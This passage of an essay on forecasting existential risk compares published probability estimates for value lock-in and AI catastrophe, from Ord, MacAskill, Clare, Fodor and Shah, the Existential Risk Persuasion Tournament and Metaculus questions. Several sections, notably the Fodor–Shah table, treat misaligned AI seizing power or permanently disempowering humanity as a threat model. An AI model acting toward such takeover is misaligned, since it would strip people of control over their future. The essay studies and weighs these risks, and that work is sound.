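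Lifland's figures show how much the risk of AI takeover can reduce the chance of lock-in by people. He gives transformative AI an 80 percent chance this century and misaligned takeover 35 percent, which leaves 45 percent for futures in which powerful AI arrives and people stay in control. If the invented 15 percent chance of lock-in applied only to those futures, the chance of lock-in by people would be about 7 percent. MacAskill's 2022 figures, as Lifland reads them, leave 30 percent for such futures, so the same calculation gives 4.5 percent. Transformative AI is thus 2.4 times as likely on Lifland's figures as on MacAskill's, but lock-in by people is only 1.5 times as likely.

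### Ranking the premises

The original chain, with a 90 percent chance of AGI, gives 13.5 percent. Varying one premise at a time shows which could change that figure most. The ranges in the table are also invented, and are wider where the evidence leaves more room for disagreement.

| Premise | Range | Resulting chance of lock-in | What supports the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant power wants lock-in | 10–90% | 3–24% | Selected historical cases and arguments about motives |
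| The result lasts | 20–80% | 5–22% | Detailed engineering arguments, but no proven way to align AGI |
| One power becomes dominant | 30–90% | 7–20% | Arguments about accelerating growth, and few forecasts |
| AGI arrives this century | 80–90% | 12–13.5% | Surveys and forecasting sites, with differing definitions |

The wish for lock-in ranks first because its estimates vary the most and have the least evidence behind them. MacAskill calls it "fairly likely" that some people would try to control the future once they could, while Clare gave only a 25 percent chance that a leader or group would try to entrench their rule. Both were estimating whether anyone would try, but the chain depends on whether the dominant power would. That probability could be lower, since a single government has only one set of leaders. It could also be higher, since people who want permanent control may try harder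 to become dominant.

The premise that the result would last has better support, because Finnveden and colleagues examined it in detail and judged trillion-year stability "more likely than not" to be feasible. But the premise also requires a real government to survive long enough to build an institution that stable. It depends on alignment too, so a low estimate may reflect an expectation of rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

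The dominance premise could change the result in the table by a factor of three, though the change shrinks or disappears if treaties and defence-dominance are just as likely to lead to lock-in. Some Metaculus forecasts bear on this premise indirectly. Forecasters there expect the world economy to be growing at about 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI, which would double output roughly every ten years. That is far faster than today but well short of the explosive growth that MacAskill thinks could turn a small lead into hegemony. Only 35 people contributed, and growth five years after AGI may be a poor guide to growth after twenty. Metaculus forecasters also gave an 87 percent chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a for-profit company and an 11 percent chance that it will be part of a government project. If a company develops it first, a government that wanted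 to use AGI to dominate the world might have to gain control of that company.

Clare's calculation is another check on the ranking because it addresses a similar question with much lower numbers. His result is about one forty-third of the 13.5 percent.

| Part of the chain | Invented example | Clare's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology arrives | 90% | 25% | 3.6 times |
| Someone who could use it wants lock-in | 50% | 25% | 2 times |
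| They gain dominance and the result lasts | 30% | 5% | 6 times |

Here, winning power and keeping it matter most, and the wish for lock-in matters least. This doesn't refute the ranking, because the invented 50 percent happens to be fairly close to Clare's 25 percent, while the table of ranges allowed for much wider disagreement. Part of the gap also arises because the estimates cover different events. Clare counted only totalitarian regimes, but a forecast of all lock-ins must also include the possibility that a liberal government locks in its values.

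The technology rows also measure slightly different things. Clare's 25 percent is the chance that entrenchment becomes technically possible, which requires more than AGI. If AGI has an 80 to 90 percent chance of arriving this century, his figure implies that entrenchment would be possible in only about 30 percent of the cases where AGI arrives. Finnveden and colleagues would put this share higher, at least given enough time after AGI. Someone who accepted both the recent AGI forecasts and Finnveden and colleagues' "more likely than not" would have to roughly double Clare's 25 percent. That would raise his total to only about 0.6 percent, because the 5 percent chance of success would not change.

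AGI ranks last only for people who accept the 2026 forecasts. It was the premise that did most to raise the estimate between 2022 and 2025, but for them it can raise the estimate very little further. Someone who thinks the forecasters are badly wrong and gives AGI a 10 percent chance this century would put the chance of lock-in at 1.5 percent in the invented chain. Even if they were certain that a dominant power would arise, want lock-in and succeed, their estimate could not exceed 10 percent unless they thought lock-in could happen without AGI.

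## How far can these numbers be trusted?

Writers in this literature have mostly relied on their own judgement to choose the probability of each premise in a chain, and they check that judgement against expert surveys and colleagues' opinions.

Ord based his one-in-ten estimate for AI on a survey of machine-learning researchers and his own judgement, and even the survey's results depended heavily on its wording. Ord notes that when the organisers asked some participants when AI would be able to do all occupations, rather than all tasks, the date by which they gave AI a 50 percent chance of doing so moved from 2061 to 2138.

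Colleagues' opinions often begin as hunches. In March 2025, Toby Tremlett hosted a written discussion on the EA Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. MacAskill wrote there that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at an institute MacAskill co-founded, replied that his gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. He added that a lot might depend on what lock-in meant, and that he hadn't thought about it much.

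When people who read one another give similar figures, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose five people would each put a risk at 2 percent on their own, but report 6 percent after reading an author who puts it at 10 percent. The six published figures average 6.7 percent, but would have averaged 3.3 percent if the author hadn't influenced the others, because averaging the published figures counts the author's opinion several times.

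### Checking Ord's table against itself

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird admitted that just knowing Ord's figures had moved him significantly towards them, because Ord had thought about the subject for much longer. This worried him, so he asked readers to publish their independent impressions.

The closest thing Aird knew to a second set of figures was an informal 2008 survey from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. Its estimates were somewhat more pessimistic than Ord's but roughly similar for total risk, AI and engineered pandemics. Aird pointed out that this similarity could mean that the estimates were about right, or that people had anchored on one another. He later published a database of existential risk estimates, hoping that a range of views would make readers less likely to anchor on one.

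Aird also asked what the table implied for people's priorities. Ord's figure for "other" risks, which include dystopia, is 20 times his figure for nuclear war. Yet 80,000 Hours then recommended work on nuclear security but not on any specific risk in the "other" row, and Ord's policy recommendations included nothing specific to those risks. Readers who trusted the table would have had reason to change their priorities, though he noted that a large risk may be hard to reduce.

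Aird's surprise at Ord's "factor of 3" had a further reason. Ord himself had argued that people estimating a risk should allow for the chance that their whole argument is mistaken. This matters most for low estimates. Suppose a reader accepts Clare's 0.3 percent for stable totalitarianism but sees a 10 percent chance that his model is badly wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 10 percent. Her overall estimate should be

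0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.3%

Most of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so making the model's own inputs more precise would hardly help.

### Fodor's much lower figures

In a review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor argued that Ord greatly overestimated the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. He also objected that the book doesn't explain how Ord derived his figures, which makes them almost impossible to criticise. Ord's two-step explanation of his AI estimate on the 80,000 Hours podcast partly answers this objection.

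For pandemics, Fodor multiplied five probabilities. He gave a 1 percent chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction could exist, 10 percent that anyone could make it within a century, 20 percent that someone would make and release it, 10 percent that public health measures would fail to stop it, and 10 percent that medicine would fail to stop it. The result is 2 in a million, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. His main reason for such a low estimate was that a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people to leave fewer than about 7,000 alive. Ebola, the deadliest infection he knew of that spreads readily between people, kills about 90 percent.

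This comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because Fodor estimated only the risk of extinction, while Ord also counted unrecoverable collapse. But that difference can account for a factor of 10,000 only if Ord thought nearly all the risk came from collapse.

Fodor used four steps to estimate the risk from AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with his own numbers for the same steps, then changed the steps.

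| Step | Fodor | Shah, if one AI takes over | Shah, if many AI systems take over together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI within a century | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| AI gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% | 5% | 10%, combined with the next step |
| It has a motive to do so | 10% | 30% | Included above |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| All steps | 0.05% | About 1.2% | About 8% |

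Shah's estimate rose nearly sevenfold when he stopped assuming that a single system would have to outmatch everyone. He expected many AI systems to exist at once and thought it unlikely that one would gain a decisive lead. The increase came from describing the event differently, not from any change in the world. Fodor's estimate might also have risen if he had described the event as Shah did in his second calculation.

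Their largest disagreement on a single step is about permanence, which is also what matters for lock-in. Fodor argued that an AI capable of making its own decisions need not keep the same goals forever, just as humans don't simply carry out the goals evolution gave them. Shah thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later change its mind in humanity's favour. Both points can be true, because an AI's goals might change a great deal without ever leading it to give people back their power. That would be permanent disempowerment but not value lock-in.

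Fodor also doubted that AI researchers could predict AGI, and listed obstacles that he thought current methods might not overcome, such as tasks with no clear measure of success. Shah predicted that AI would handle such tasks well within five years. In March 2023, about two and a half years later, he added that systems like ChatGPT had done so. This weakens Fodor's case on timelines, but his estimate depends much more on the other three steps. Raising his 50 percent for this step to 100 percent would only double his total to 0.1 percent.

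Richard Ngo, who also took part in the exchange, shared Shah's concern but rejected one of his main arguments for it. He said that no online source made a satisfactory case that AGI would be dangerous, and that the pieces of a compelling argument were scattered among people's heads and private notes. An outsider in 2020 therefore had little way to tell whether insiders' estimates were high because they had better arguments or just because they were influenced by one another's confidence.

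Estimates can also change as people copy them. Fodor's AI figure was 0.0005, or 0.05 percent. The EA Forum's summary of a later forecasting tournament gives it as 0.0005 percent, a hundred times lower.

### A tournament to settle the disagreement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the most serious attempt so far to find out whether debate would bring such estimates together. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats and superforecasters. They made individual forecasts, then revised them in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

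The institute could pay for accuracy on short-range questions once the results were known, but it couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-range ones. For forecasts beyond 2030, it therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

| Event | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
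| AI kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first three rows come from the tournament, which counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. The last two come from a later survey of a smaller group, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to six when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, and to just over two when they also estimated the risk by 2200 instead of 2100. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about when AI would cause extinction rather than whether it would.

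Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions but didn't.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm their views, since they faced little risk of embarrassment over forecasts for distant dates. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after AGI arrives, since someone who believed that would have no reason to make unusual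 forecasts for 2024.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants gave more ordinary explanations for the failure to converge. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that written comments suited such complex topics and had wanted calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The failure to converge is therefore good evidence that online debate doesn't settle these questions, but weaker evidence that no other method could.

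The groups were also not neutral samples. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. People who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and disease, perhaps because they had better reasons to worry about all these risks or because they were more inclined to worry.

The way the institute asked its questions may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, than when they answered in percentages. A commenter put the difference at six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute agreed that the effect was surprisingly large. Its size among tournament participants is unknown, but the employee expected it to be smaller because participants had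 more considered views or more practice with probabilities.

### What the first results showed

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

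These results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both overestimated progress in clean energy. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, though the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was not significantly correlated with their estimates of long-term risk.

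The AI results give superforecasters a reason to expect AGI sooner. But superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 even assuming AGI by 2070, so correcting their timelines would still leave their estimates far below the experts'. The dispute is about what happens after AGI, which no benchmark has tested. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

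### Has anyone asked forecasters about lock-in?

The tournament's main risk questions defined catastrophe and extinction by the number of deaths, so a dictatorship that killed fewer than a tenth of the world's people and then ruled for a billion years would count as neither. No published survey appears to have asked forecasters directly for the probability of lock-in or permanent dystopia, though several have included similar questions.

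Metaculus based its question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) on *Five Worlds of AI*, an essay by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. In mid-2025, 230 forecasters divided their probabilities among the five worlds as follows.

| AI world | Probability |
|---|---|
| Futurama | 27.1% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% |
| Singularia | 20% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% |
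| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% |

A similar market, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, summarises AI-Dystopia as a world in which "AI tech produces great harm but our civilization recognizably continues". That description doesn't require the harm to be permanent. Metaculus will settle its question in 2050, and Aaronson and Barak, who declined to assign probabilities to their worlds, say that humanity could move from one to another. A 25% probability of AI-Dystopia is therefore not an estimate of the probability of lock-in.

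Other questions mix lock-in with different outcomes. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were sceptical about AI risk and people who were concerned about it. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 percent. These forecasts would cover a permanent dystopia if its inhabitants were miserable, but not if they were content. They would also cover a century of misery that later ended.

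A 2026 survey of people working on AI safety came closer to asking about permanence, with a question on "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment". But that question combines extinction with rule by AI, and it is unclear whether it covers rule by a few people using obedient AI. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that people who doubt the risk rarely become AI safety leaders, so the survey's average answer would be higher than the average among experts in general.

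Forecasters can also estimate the chance of an earlier step towards lock-in. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they gave a 5 percent chance that at least five of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. Observers could check that forecast, but it wouldn't show lock-in even if it came true, because an authoritarian government in 2040 might fall in 2050.

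### Why lock-in is harder to forecast than extinction

Extinction is easy to define. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a Metaculus question whose answer depends on whether any humans are left, and 142 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 2 percent. A related question is whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000, which someone could in principle count. A no would be easy to recognise on either question, though after a yes there would probably be nobody left to score the forecasts.

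Observers might not be able to tell whether lock-in had happened. If a world government had ruled for thirty years by 2100, they could confirm that it existed but not that it would last. If there were no world government, lock-in might still have happened through a treaty or an early division of space. Even rulers might not know when their control had become irreversible, since they can entrench themselves gradually.

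*Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would judge questions with no clear test. A council could decide whether one country had become dominant. But to settle a question about lock-in, it would have to forecast the next million years, so its verdict would be another credence. It might also have to judge a regime while living under it.

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes but rewards people for predicting their peers' forecasts, which may all be wrong. In the tournament, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better.

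Even a clear result would reveal little about which forecaster's estimate was better. Suppose one forecaster gives lock-in a 10 percent chance this century and another gives it 1 percent, and everyone agrees in 2100 that it hasn't happened. The first had given that outcome 90 percent and the second 99 percent, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. Favouring one of them by 20 to 1 would take about 32 independent questions of this kind, all with the same answer, and no forecaster will have that many on lock-in.

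### Why state numbers at all?

These problems apply to the judgement behind an estimate, whether the author gives a number or a phrase. In Tremlett's discussion, MacAskill's "quite a bit more likely" than extinction conveys little until readers know how likely he thinks extinction is. In the same discussion, Fin Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth goes extinct this century at much less than 1 percent, because he counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life. MacAskill put the chance of passing the point of no return for such an extinction at 1 to 5 percent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said about 90 percent without a global moratorium on superintelligence, partly because he didn't think AI successors would matter morally. Only the numbers showed how much the participants disagreed, which led them to explain what they meant by extinction.

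A number is also hard to trust when the event it refers to is undefined. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people use "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, to mean anything from literal extinction to loss of control over society. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Different definitions can't explain all of this gap, but readers can't tell how much they explain unless both men estimate the probability of the same event by the same deadline.

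People also need at least a rough idea of how large a risk is to make decisions about it. Fodor said his own figures shouldn't be taken very seriously, but he still thought it important to estimate risks as accurately as possible, because people should divide their efforts roughly in proportion to the risks. He also warned that exaggerating risks would make the people who raise them less credible.

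How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the alternatives being compared. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold on extinction from AI, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. The difference didn't matter for that choice, but one that large could matter a great deal to a funder choosing between lock-in and engineered pandemics. Lock-in would be about a tenth as likely as Ord's 1 in 30 for pandemics if we use Clare's 0.3 percent for stable totalitarianism, and three times as likely if we use the 10 percent that MacAskill gave as a minimum in 2022.
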